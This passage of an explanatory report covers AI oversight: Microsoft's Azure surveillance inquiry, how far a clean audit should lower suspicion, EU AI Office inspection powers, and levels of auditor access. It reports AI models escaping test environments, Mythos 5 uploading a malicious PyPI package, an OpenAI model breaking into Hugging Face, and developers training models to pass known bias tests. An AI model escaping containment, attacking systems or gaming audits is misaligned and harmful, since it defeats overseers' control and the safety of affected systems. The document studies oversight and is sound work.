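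Whether Microsoft found a breach is less clear than many accounts suggest. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reported that the review had "determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance. In public, the company said only that it had found support for elements of the story, and did not say outright that the ministry had broken its terms of service. But Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*, reported that Microsoft privately told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated those terms. That report and Microsoft's decision to cut off a government customer make a breach very likely.

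Disabling the services ended Microsoft's part in storing the data, but the surveillance probably continued. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon Web Services, and The Decoder reported that the data appeared to have left the country after the story came out.

### The privacy argument

Microsoft left the files closed on principle. Smith described privacy as a fundamental right and argued that customers must be able to trust the company's services completely. A hospital or a newspaper would have good reason to leave Azure if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever someone accused that customer of breaking the terms. But because the files stayed closed, nobody at Microsoft can confirm what the ministry stored, which The Decoder considers a major gap in the inquiry.

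But privacy explains only part of the failure in May. The storage figures were in Microsoft's business data, which its reviewers could have examined without opening any customer files. Microsoft has not said whether the reviewers didn't look at the figures or looked and saw nothing odd in a defence ministry storing so much data.

A contract can also allow limited checks on a military customer. It might require the customer to explain a sudden rise in storage use, for example, or let an independent examiner inspect a sample of files after a credible allegation. Either clause would reduce the customer's privacy far less than a general permission for the supplier to read its data.

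### How the inquiry closed

Microsoft ended the inquiry on 4 June 2026, a date given by Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft announced five follow-up steps:

1. A better review of national security work before it signs a contract.
2. A review of how it oversees security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
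3. Periodic reviews of its use policies, and of how they apply when a project or the political situation changes.
4. More guidance for employees on the policies and on when to escalate a question.
5. A new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns, anonymously if they wish.

The review of clearances could matter most if the reports about the Israeli subsidiary are right, because an employee with a foreign government's clearance may learn what a project is for and be forbidden to tell headquarters. The guidance and the reporting channel should also help if employees trust them. The five steps include no routine check of usage data. According to the leaked documents, Unit 8200's leaders hoped to increase their stored data tenfold over a few years, and none of the steps commits Microsoft to noticing such growth.

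Microsoft's five-page summary of findings did not satisfy shareholders who wanted an assessment of its human rights due diligence, meaning its own checks for abuses linked to its business. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft’s Summary-of-Findings Report* (2026) gives their reasons: the summary did not explain the investigators' methods, it dealt with one contract, and Microsoft had already announced most of the steps in it. The shareholders also pointed out that journalists had detected misuse that the company's own checks had missed.

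That last objection is hard to answer, because an inquiry into one newspaper's allegations reveals little about hundreds of other subscriptions. Microsoft's board opposed the same proposal in 2025 on the ground that the company's due diligence was already robust, according to The National's *Microsoft shareholders reject Gaza-related human rights review proposal* (2025). The proposal failed that December with just over 26 percent support. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), which also puts the number of active Israeli military subscriptions at 635 or more. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) had already called for a review of all Microsoft's contracts with Israeli authorities.

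EFF, a digital rights organisation, and five other groups claimed in a joint letter that Covington, the law firm running the second review, had also carried out the first. Microsoft has never named the firm it used in May. If the groups are right, Covington was re-examining its own finding of no evidence, an awkward position for any investigator. But the second review reached a different result, which counts against the suspicion that the firm was protecting its earlier work.

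In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties sent internal Microsoft files to Ireland's Data Protection Commission and alleged that the company's Irish business had facilitated illegal mass processing of surveillance data. Microsoft disputed the group's criticism of its inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reported that the complaint also cites employees' allegations that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. If those allegations are true, an inspector who found no recordings in those data centres now would learn very little.

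In this case, a customer very probably broke a supplier's terms on the supplier's own servers. By the supplier's account, its leaders did not notice until outsiders reported it, even though they had recently commissioned a review. The case does not show how often this happens elsewhere, because reviews that correctly find no misuse rarely make news and breaches that no one exposes are not counted.

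### How far a clean report should lower suspicion

A finding of "no evidence" means only that nobody has found a trace of a breach. It becomes evidence that no breach occurred if the check would probably have found a trace had there been one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information, shows how much the finding should lower the probability of a breach.

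Suppose the supplier in the invented example thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the agency is making prohibited requests. This is the prior, the estimate before the check. The check has a detection probability of 10 percent and never raises a false alarm. Now imagine 1,000 agencies in the same position:

1. 200 of them are in breach and 800 are not.
2. The check catches 10 percent of the 200, which is 20 agencies. The other 180 get a clean report.
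3. All 800 compliant agencies get a clean report too.
4. That makes 980 clean reports, 180 of them for agencies in breach. 180 ÷ 980 = 18.4 percent.

The clean report has lowered the chance of a breach only from 20 percent to 18.4 percent, which hardly justifies the check. With a detection probability of 95 percent, the check catches 190 of the 200 breaches and misses 10. Those 10 are among 810 clean reports, so the chance of a breach after a clean report is 10 ÷ 810, or 1.2 percent.

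With *p* for the prior and *d* for the detection probability, the general formula is:

chance of a breach after a clean report = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

For the weaker check, this gives 0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8), or 0.18 ÷ 0.98, the same 18.4 percent. The table also includes a more suspicious supplier, whose prior is 50 percent.

| Detection probability | Chance of a breach after a clean report, prior 20% | Chance of a breach after a clean report, prior 50% |
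|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 18.4% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 95% | 1.2% | 4.8% |

A supplier that receives no data from the agency's servers belongs in the top row. It could truthfully report every month that it had found no evidence of misuse, but those reports should reassure nobody. New York's regulator did little better with its review of hiring audits. At its detection probability of about 6 percent, a clean report would lower a 20 percent estimate of the chance of wrongdoing to 19 percent.

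Repeating a weak check helps if each attempt has an independent chance of finding a breach. Ten independent checks, each with a 10 percent chance of detecting a breach, would all miss it about 35 percent of the time, so ten clean reports would lower the probability of a breach from 20 percent to 8 percent. But if every check depends on the same employees' answers, and those employees are hiding something, the later reports add no evidence to the first. The same caution applies to Microsoft's internal and external reviews in May 2025, if both relied on the same staff in Israel.

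False alarms also weaken a clean report. If the check that catches 10 percent of breaches also wrongly flagged 10 percent of compliant agencies, only 720 of the 800 compliant agencies would get a clean report. The 180 missed breaches would then make up 20 percent of the 900 clean reports, the same as the prior. A clean report would provide no information, because the check would raise the alarm equally often whether or not there was a breach.

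In practice, the two inputs are hard to estimate. The prior is a judgement about the customer's motives, its record and any allegations against it, and people will disagree about it. The detection probability can sometimes be measured. For a random sample of requests, it can be calculated from the sample's size and how common breaches are. For interviews and document reviews, an overseer can look at how the method performed on known cases. Missing one known breach is evidence that a method is weak, but not proof. A check that detects 10 percent of breaches is 18 times as likely to miss a given breach as one that detects 95 percent, but the better check still misses one in twenty.

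The chance of detecting a breach also depends on the kind of breach. If Microsoft engineers had built a targeting tool for the army, many employees would have known about it, so interviews and emails might well have revealed it. But those sources were a poor way to learn what was in a customer's audio files. The same finding of "no evidence" can therefore count strongly against one allegation and hardly at all against another.

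### Questions to ask of a clean report

If the report's issuer cannot answer the questions about records and sources, it is safest to assume that the review was unlikely to detect misuse, and to leave the prior probability of misuse almost unchanged.

- **What exactly were the checkers looking for?** Storing intercepted calls can break a supplier's terms even if nobody proves that the recordings led to an airstrike. A finding about harm does not settle a question about surveillance.
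- **Would a breach have left a trace in the records they examined?** The four questions for mapping a limit will help to answer this.
- **What did they leave out?** Compare the exclusions in the report with everywhere the breach could have happened. In May 2025 Microsoft's list omitted the contents of files on Azure.
- **Who supplied the information?** Answers from people who work closely with the customer need support from records those people do not control.
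- **Had the same checkers reported on this before, and who chose and paid them?**
- **Which users, contracts and dates does the finding cover?** A clean report on one unit in March is no evidence about another unit, or about April.
- **Has this method ever caught a breach?** If not, the overseer can plant some harmless test cases and count how many the checkers find.
- **What result would have led them to report a problem?** If only an admission by the customer would have been enough, a clean report was almost certain from the start.

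## Turning a regulator's legal powers into an actual inspection

Unlike Microsoft, which could open its own business records whenever it chose, a regulator starts outside the company. It has to use its legal powers to request access, obtain that access, and produce a finding that would stand up in court. The fullest example so far is the European Commission's AI Office, which has had binding powers over the providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. These models can do many different tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems, but the delay does not affect these powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

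An inspection that changes anything takes six steps:

| Step | Main article of the AI Act | What the Office depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that the model exists | 52 | The company's own report |
| Obtain documents | 91 | Knowing what to ask for, and of whom |
| Obtain access | 92 | A company that complies, and a secure way to work on the model |
| Test the model | 92 | Evaluators, and the right version of the model |
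| Interpret the results | None | Specialists, and a standard to judge against |
| Order a change | 93, with fines under 101 | Evidence, and the political will to use it |

An inspection leads to a changed model only if all six steps in this chain succeed. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 26 percent of inspections would end in a changed model (0.8 to the power of six). If one step succeeded only 10 percent of the time, the overall success rate could not exceed 10 percent, however much the other five improved.

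### Learning of a model and asking for documents

The Act relies on companies to report themselves. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that its model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, as *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. The original Act set the threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which the company counts itself. A provider may argue that its model is safe despite its size, and the Commission may classify a model on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its reach in the EU market. The duty to notify begins when a company knows it is developing such a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so the notice can arrive well before release.

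Article 91 lets the Office demand technical documentation and anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and uses its formal powers only when those are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, who writes as a representative of model providers, dates them to the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set asked about security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, and it reportedly went to some of the most advanced developers. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, so a formal power was the obvious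 tool for that group.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. A company need not answer a simple request when the Office is supervising an AI system rather than a model, although a misleading answer can bring a fine. But a model provider that ignores its letter risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the maximum fine for refusing documents or access as 1 percent. The higher figure is correct, because Article 101 applies the same 3 percent limit to those refusals as to the other breaches it lists.

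### Getting access to the model

If the documents are insufficient, or the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers it regulates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for:

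- access through an API, or the internal access that the company's own employees have;
- the source code;
- the weights, which are the numbers a model has learned in training;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running.

The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Office would struggle to justify taking the weights for a test that needs only an API. Each decision must name the technical means of access and a deadline. It may also set a minimum speed and capacity. Without these minimums, a company could formally comply while providing a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

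The Commission can also make a company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise the company could learn which tests the regulator uses and prepare its next model for them. The usual advice to keep records still applies to everything except the evaluators' own activity.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that the March draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. The adopted text gives companies at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft.

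The clause also mentions real-time or near-real-time data feeds, with the Commission setting the method and duration. Such a feed would turn a one-off inspection into monitoring. But the clause covers how companies transmit information and creates no separate right to demand a feed.

None of this allows a surprise visit. According to Mondaq, the Article 75a power to inspect premises and interview people there applies to AI systems that the Office supervises. A company that makes both a model and a chatbot built on it falls under both sets of rules, so the Office may be able to enter its premises because of the chatbot, even though it could not do so because of the model.

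### From a test result to an order

The Office can test a model with its own staff or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can call on a scientific panel of 60 specialists. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford.

Interpreting the results is harder than the legal texts suggest. If the evaluators find that a model can write working malware, whether the company is in breach depends on what it was required to do about that capability. Most of the leading developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the code lets developers define their own risk tiers and criteria for acceptable risk. The evaluators may therefore have to argue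 that the company's standard was too lax, which is harder than showing that it missed a fixed one.

Once the Office has a finding, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*. Although these measures are called requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

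In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the available evidence points to a breach. A regulator that has never examined the model would have to get that evidence from an incident or someone else's tests.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it described as better than humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. European officials wanted to examine the model but had no power to compel Anthropic to let them.

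Anthropic declined to attend a hearing at the European Parliament on 6 May, citing short notice. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, who heads the AI Office, told the hearing that talks with Anthropic had not led to access to its model. Sioli nonetheless spoke of "our analysis of the model", which was presumably based on what Anthropic had published or told the Office. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers took effect in August.

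In June Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the talks then turned to "secure access" on the European side. A model that can break into computer networks is an attractive target for theft, so an agency that asks for one needs a secure place to use it. ENISA may therefore have been partly responsible for the wait of about three months that followed. Some commentators counted ENISA among the model's users in June, before testing had begun.

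By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Astra reached the agency within about a week of its release on 3 September, whereas Mythos took five months from its first announcement.

The power to evaluate is in Article 92 of the Act. The Next Web, which calls this episode one of the first clear examples of the Act at work, places the power in Article 55, which sets out the companies' duties. The public record shows an agreement between Anthropic and a cybersecurity agency but no access decision by the Commission. So the episode shows how long negotiation can take, but it did not test the new procedure.

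Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. Anthropic has released Mythos 5.1, a restricted version with different safeguards. If ENISA has a version that refuses dangerous requests, a reassuring result might come from the refusals and show little about what the model could do without them. If it has a version with fewer safeguards, an alarming result might not apply to the version customers use. It is also unknown whether the agency can examine the model's internals or only send prompts. Readers will need to know both the configuration and the type of access to interpret ENISA's findings.

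The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. European regulators had been asking about Mythos 5 for months, and this information came from its developer.

### Thirty-six people

The AI Office unit that evaluates advanced models, known as A3, has about 36 staff. Press reports in the summer gave that figure for the whole office, which is much larger. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, applied it to the unit. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article drawing on Politico, counts 37 officials in A3 and notes that it is one of six units.

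*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most complete breakdown of the AI Office's staff. A Commission official said that 38 of the 145 staff work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had earlier told a member of parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people. The small difference could be due to departures or the date of the count.

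Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was already adding 38 people, but Soares describes those posts as a proposal that still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so it is too early to count them.

The safety unit has to judge how each leading developer assesses its risks, follow new releases, and be ready to evaluate a model when something goes wrong. The compliance team has 34 people, and more than 30 companies have received letters about training data alone. Recent amendments to the Act also give the Office sole charge of AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms. Pour Demain, a policy organisation that Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for model supervision by 2030, about four times the size of the current safety unit.

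Funding new posts would not be enough to fill them. tportal reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that jobs were advertised at $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn more than $1 million.

The shortage affects some steps more than others. A few lawyers can send the same letter to thirty companies, but reading the replies takes longer, and evaluating a single advanced model may occupy a large part of the unit for weeks. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigning research group, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That is sensible, though the Office would see less of the other providers.

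### Models that never leave the company

A leading developer's most capable model may be one that only its own employees use. When a model is released, customers complain, researchers publish tests, and competitors look for faults, all of which helps a regulator find problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that internal use produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them.

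The paper's central point is that the law is circular. To show that it has authority over a model, a regulator needs to know how much computation went into training the model, what the model can do and how the company uses it. But the regulator can compel disclosure of this information only after showing that it has authority. A power to demand documents on request is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know there is anything to request.

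The AI Office has the most difficulty with developers it has never heard of. It already knows the leading developers and can ask them in a formal letter whether they have unreleased models above the threshold. A company could still reply that such models are outside the Office's authority, and the law on that point is unsettled. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings of Article 2 that would cover internal use and tests them against objections, including an exemption for scientific research. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, by the law firm Weil, starts from the opposite position, that a purely internal model is generally outside the Act unless it is essential to a product or service or affects individuals' rights.

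In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI later reported that an internal-only research model had played the broadest confirmed part. On Weil's reading, a regulator would have to ask whether that model was essential to a product or affected anyone's rights. Nobody outside OpenAI could have answered that question before the break-in.

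Even if the Act covers internal models, the Office receives less documentation about them. Under the Code of Practice, the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due when the company places the model on the market. Until then, the Office mostly has the company's general description of its safety procedures. The code requires reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life, so the Office may learn of an accident without having seen what led to it.

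Internal models also keep changing. A company may assess a model in January, train it further on its own code in February, and connect it to new tools in March. If the company judges each change too small to matter, nothing triggers a new assessment, even though the March model may be far more capable than the January one. Changes to a released product are easier to notice because it has version numbers and customers who see when it behaves differently.

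California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further than the EU on internal use. Every quarter, large developers must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally. The company writes this summary itself, and the paper finds no mechanism in either law for checking it. New York also requires large developers to register and renew every two years, which helps the state identify developers it didn't know about, but the register doesn't list their models. Both laws refer to using a model "extensively" inside a company without defining the word, so a developer can delay its review by deciding that its use is not yet extensive.

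### Models that anyone can download

When a model's weights are downloadable, the AI Office can copy the model and test it without asking anyone's permission. But it cannot see who else uses copies of the model, just as Meta cannot with Llama.

The Act places its duties on providers. Open-source models are partly exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) explains that this is not enough because, although the rules extend beyond Europe's border, people can copy a model file without the provider's involvement. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model in January 2025, Italy banned the app within 72 hours, but the weights stayed freely available, including on Hugging Face. An Article 93 order to withdraw or recall a model would not affect copies that people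 had already downloaded.

CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposes putting duties on the platforms that distribute the files. The regulator would then have a company to contact, and might learn from download records how far a dangerous model had spread. CEPS concedes that the files also move through mirror sites and torrents (direct exchanges between users), so the platforms could slow the spread of a model but not stop it. The duties would help most in the first hours after a release, before many people had made copies.

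### The American position

The US federal government has tested models by agreement with the companies that make them. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. Such an agreement can start quickly and may give evaluators access before the public, whereas the EU had to argue with Anthropic for months to get such access. But the agreement lasts only as long as the company wants it to, and the company can decide what to show.

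Washington has other ways to act on a model. According to CEPS, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to take Mythos and Fable 5, its more heavily guarded public version, offline worldwide because someone claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Fable 5 had been released three days earlier. The EU had no say in the decision, despite its detailed statute.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally could therefore refuse to cooperate without violating the ban.

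By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals, which Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in how the regulator would get its information:

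- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

While ENISA waited for Mythos, Anthropic could keep supplying it to the organisations it had chosen. If the company had needed approval before release, it would have lost sales every week it withheld something the regulator needed. But an approval rule would not cover a model that the company kept in-house, and a regulator with as few evaluators as the AI Office would face intense pressure to decide quickly.

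Resident evaluators are the better way to oversee internal deployment. Someone who works in the building can learn of a model before the company has anything to notify the regulator about, and can see it change between formal assessments. This depends on whether the drafters let evaluators look at any model or only at those the company lists, and on whether evaluators can report what they see without the company's consent. Resident evaluation would also require many specialists, whom the AI Office has found hard to recruit.

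### Whether powers matter without the staff to use them

The argument that formal powers change how companies behave rests mainly on the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, followed by TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission demanding information and publishing preliminary findings.

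The mechanism is plausible because a formal request takes little effort to send, and answering it badly is risky. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, pointed out in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own." The regulator can punish a false statement without proving that the model was dangerous, which would be much harder.

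The Mythos case supports this argument somewhat. Anthropic made its offer in June, after the Commission had said publicly that it would use its August powers if it had to. But the Commission has not said whether this pressure prompted the offer. Competition may explain it just as well, since OpenAI had offered access to its own model in May, while Anthropic was still refusing.

Much of the answer to this argument also comes from Christoph. The team behind the platform cases was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience in competition law. His evidence that platforms changed course comes from observing their conduct, not measuring it. More importantly, disclosure is only the second of the six steps. New York's regulator overlooked most of the potential problems in the hiring audits it read, and a model developer's safety report is much harder to interpret. A company that expects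 the Office to evaluate only a few models a year takes little risk by describing its own models too favorably, however large the maximum fine is.

The Office also has to be willing to act on what it finds. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. That threat could make a small unit hesitate as it prepares its first case against an American developer.

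For now, the powers will probably help the Office get documents from reluctant companies and may give it earlier access to a few important models. Findings that contradict a developer's own account will be much rarer until the Office has more evaluators. The Office could make such findings more likely by sending the same questions to every company that signed the Code of Practice, as Christoph suggests. Comparing the answers takes far fewer people than testing each model, and if one company's answer differs sharply from the rest, that is a good reason to test its model first.

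## Choosing how much access an inspection needs and who carries it out

An overseer entitled to inspect a model, as the AI Office now is, still has to decide how deeply to look and whom to send. It is better to write down the question first and then ask for the least access needed to answer it, because deeper access takes longer to negotiate, exposes more of the company's secrets and needs specialists who are in short supply.

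The question has to be narrow enough to have an answer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they run any tests, because the definition limits what they can claim afterwards. The guidance comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It covers only automated tests, mostly of what models can do, but the advice suits any inspection. "Is this model safe?" is too vague to match to a level of access. These questions are easier:

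| Question | Least access that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Can a user get the released product to explain how to carry out a certain attack? | An ordinary account, with the safeguards on |
| Could the model explain it if the safeguards failed? | Queries to a version without refusals or filters |
| How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | The probabilities behind its answers |
| Does the model use an applicant's ethnicity internally? | Its internal signals, and permission to change them |
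| Did the company follow its own release procedure? | Documents and interviews, with no access to the model |

### Four kinds of access

The usual terms for types of access come from Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They borrowed black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and added "outside-the-box" for information about how a company built and used a system. At the time, outside audits of the leading models relied mainly on black-box access. The paper concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that closer scrutiny needs deeper access and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had.

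An auditor with black-box access sends inputs and reads the outputs. One harmful answer proves that the system can produce it, but harmless answers prove much less, because nobody can try every possible input and black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). The company reveals few secrets, since the auditor sees only what a customer might see.

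Some black-box access goes well beyond what a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes access to versions from earlier in training, a version that never learned to refuse, and the model's written reasoning, as well as the ability to switch off filters. These let an auditor tell whether a model cannot do something or is refusing to do it. However, a malicious auditor could ask the version that never learned to refuse for help with a cyberattack.

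Grey-box access also shows the auditor some of the model's internal signals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word or some of its activations, the values it computes while processing an input. These signals make measurements more precise, but they only partly explain an answer. Someone can also use the probabilities to work out the model's size and details of its design, which a competitor would like to know.

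White-box access lets an auditor examine the whole model, including its weights and its gradients, which measure how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output. The auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing at them, and can change an internal signal to see whether the answer changes. But the methods for interpreting these signals are imperfect, and an auditor cannot learn from the model's internals how the company uses it. White-box access is also the most dangerous kind to grant, because an auditor may be able to reconstruct the weights.

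A company can reduce that danger without refusing access. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors develop tests on a mock model and the developer then runs them on the real one. Auditors can also work at the company's offices, on its machines. Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer's own employees may be more likely than auditors to take know-how to a competitor, because competitors keep trying to hire them.

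Outside-the-box access covers documents, source code, training data and staff. Inspectors can use it to learn what the company knew, what it decided and whether it followed its procedures, but not how the model behaves. The records may also be sparse, since Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often treat documentation as optional. This access could expose secrets, including the recipe for the training data and the weak points of the safeguards. An auditor with several clients may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. However, the company can disclose information in stages. For training data, Charnock and colleagues start with a list of excluded topics and sources, move on to the proportion of hazardous material, and end with controlled searches of the data itself.

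A contract should list the permitted forms of access one by one rather than rely on these labels, because experts define them differently. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the auditor's own examples, can bring back abilities that safety training had suppressed. Casper and colleagues class it as white-box access, and Charnock and colleagues class most of it as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists it as outside-the-box. A company that has promised "grey-box access" could therefore cite a respectable source to justify refusing fine-tuning.

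### Testing one claim at each level

Suppose the agency in the invented example uses the model to recommend whether to approve grant applications, and an auditor has to check the claim "this model does not treat group X worse". The auditor first defines "worse" to mean that an application from group X is less likely to be recommended for approval than an otherwise identical one. Another possible definition is a higher rate of mistaken rejections, and the claim can be true under one definition and false under another.

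With black-box access, the auditor writes 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's group. The recommendations match in every pair. If the pairs are a random sample of real applications, the result rules out frequent bias. If the group changed the recommendation in 0.3 percent of cases, the chance of 1,000 matches would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5 percent. But if all of the agency's 1,000,000 monthly requests were applications, a rate just below 0.3 percent would still affect almost 3,000 applications a month.

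The larger problem is that very different models could have produced the same 1,000 matches:

- Model A ignores the applicant's group.
- Model B marks down postcodes where most residents belong to group X. Both applications in each pair had the same postcode, so the test could not detect this.
- Model C marks group X down only in applications written in Spanish, and all the auditor's pairs were in English.

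The auditor can vary the postcodes to look for Model B and add Spanish applications to look for Model C, but only after thinking of those possibilities. Whether Model B breaks the claim depends on whether "otherwise identical" includes the postcode. A developer that knows the test pairs can also train its model to pass on those pairs and leave the bias in place elsewhere.

Disproving the claim is much easier. If the recommendations had differed in 50 pairs, always to the disadvantage of group X, the auditor could have concluded that the claim was false without access to the weights.

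Grey-box access can reveal a bias that does not appear in the recommendations. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 90 percent for one application and 70 percent for an otherwise identical one from group X. The system always returns the likelier answer, so it recommends approval for both, however often the auditor repeats the query. The probabilities show that group membership affects the model's output and that a weaker application from group X might be rejected where an identical one from outside the group would be approved, but they do not show why the group matters.

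With white-box access, the auditor can adapt a test that Casper and colleagues propose for political bias. The auditor trains a simple program, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether an applicant belongs to group X. If the probe does no better than chance, the model probably does not represent the group at all. This is stronger evidence for the claim than any number of matching pairs, but it is not proof, because a better probe might succeed. If the probe does succeed, the activations contain the information but the model may not use it, so the auditor alters that signal and checks whether the recommendation changes.

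Outside-the-box access might let the auditor explain the bias. If the auditor learns that the developer trained the model on old decisions by officials who rejected group X more often, the auditor knows what to look for. The agency's records show what happened to real applicants, including cases where an official overruled the model.

In practice, I would not be tempted to climb the levels in order.

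Checking paired queries and outcome records takes little effort, and either check may disprove the claim within days. White-box tests are worth requesting when the model has passed both checks and a hidden bias would affect many people.

### What an audit result supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading how much confidence an audit of a leading developer deserves. The cost figures are loose estimates.

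| Level | Time and cost | Main evidence | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries, some internal documents, the company's own statements | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
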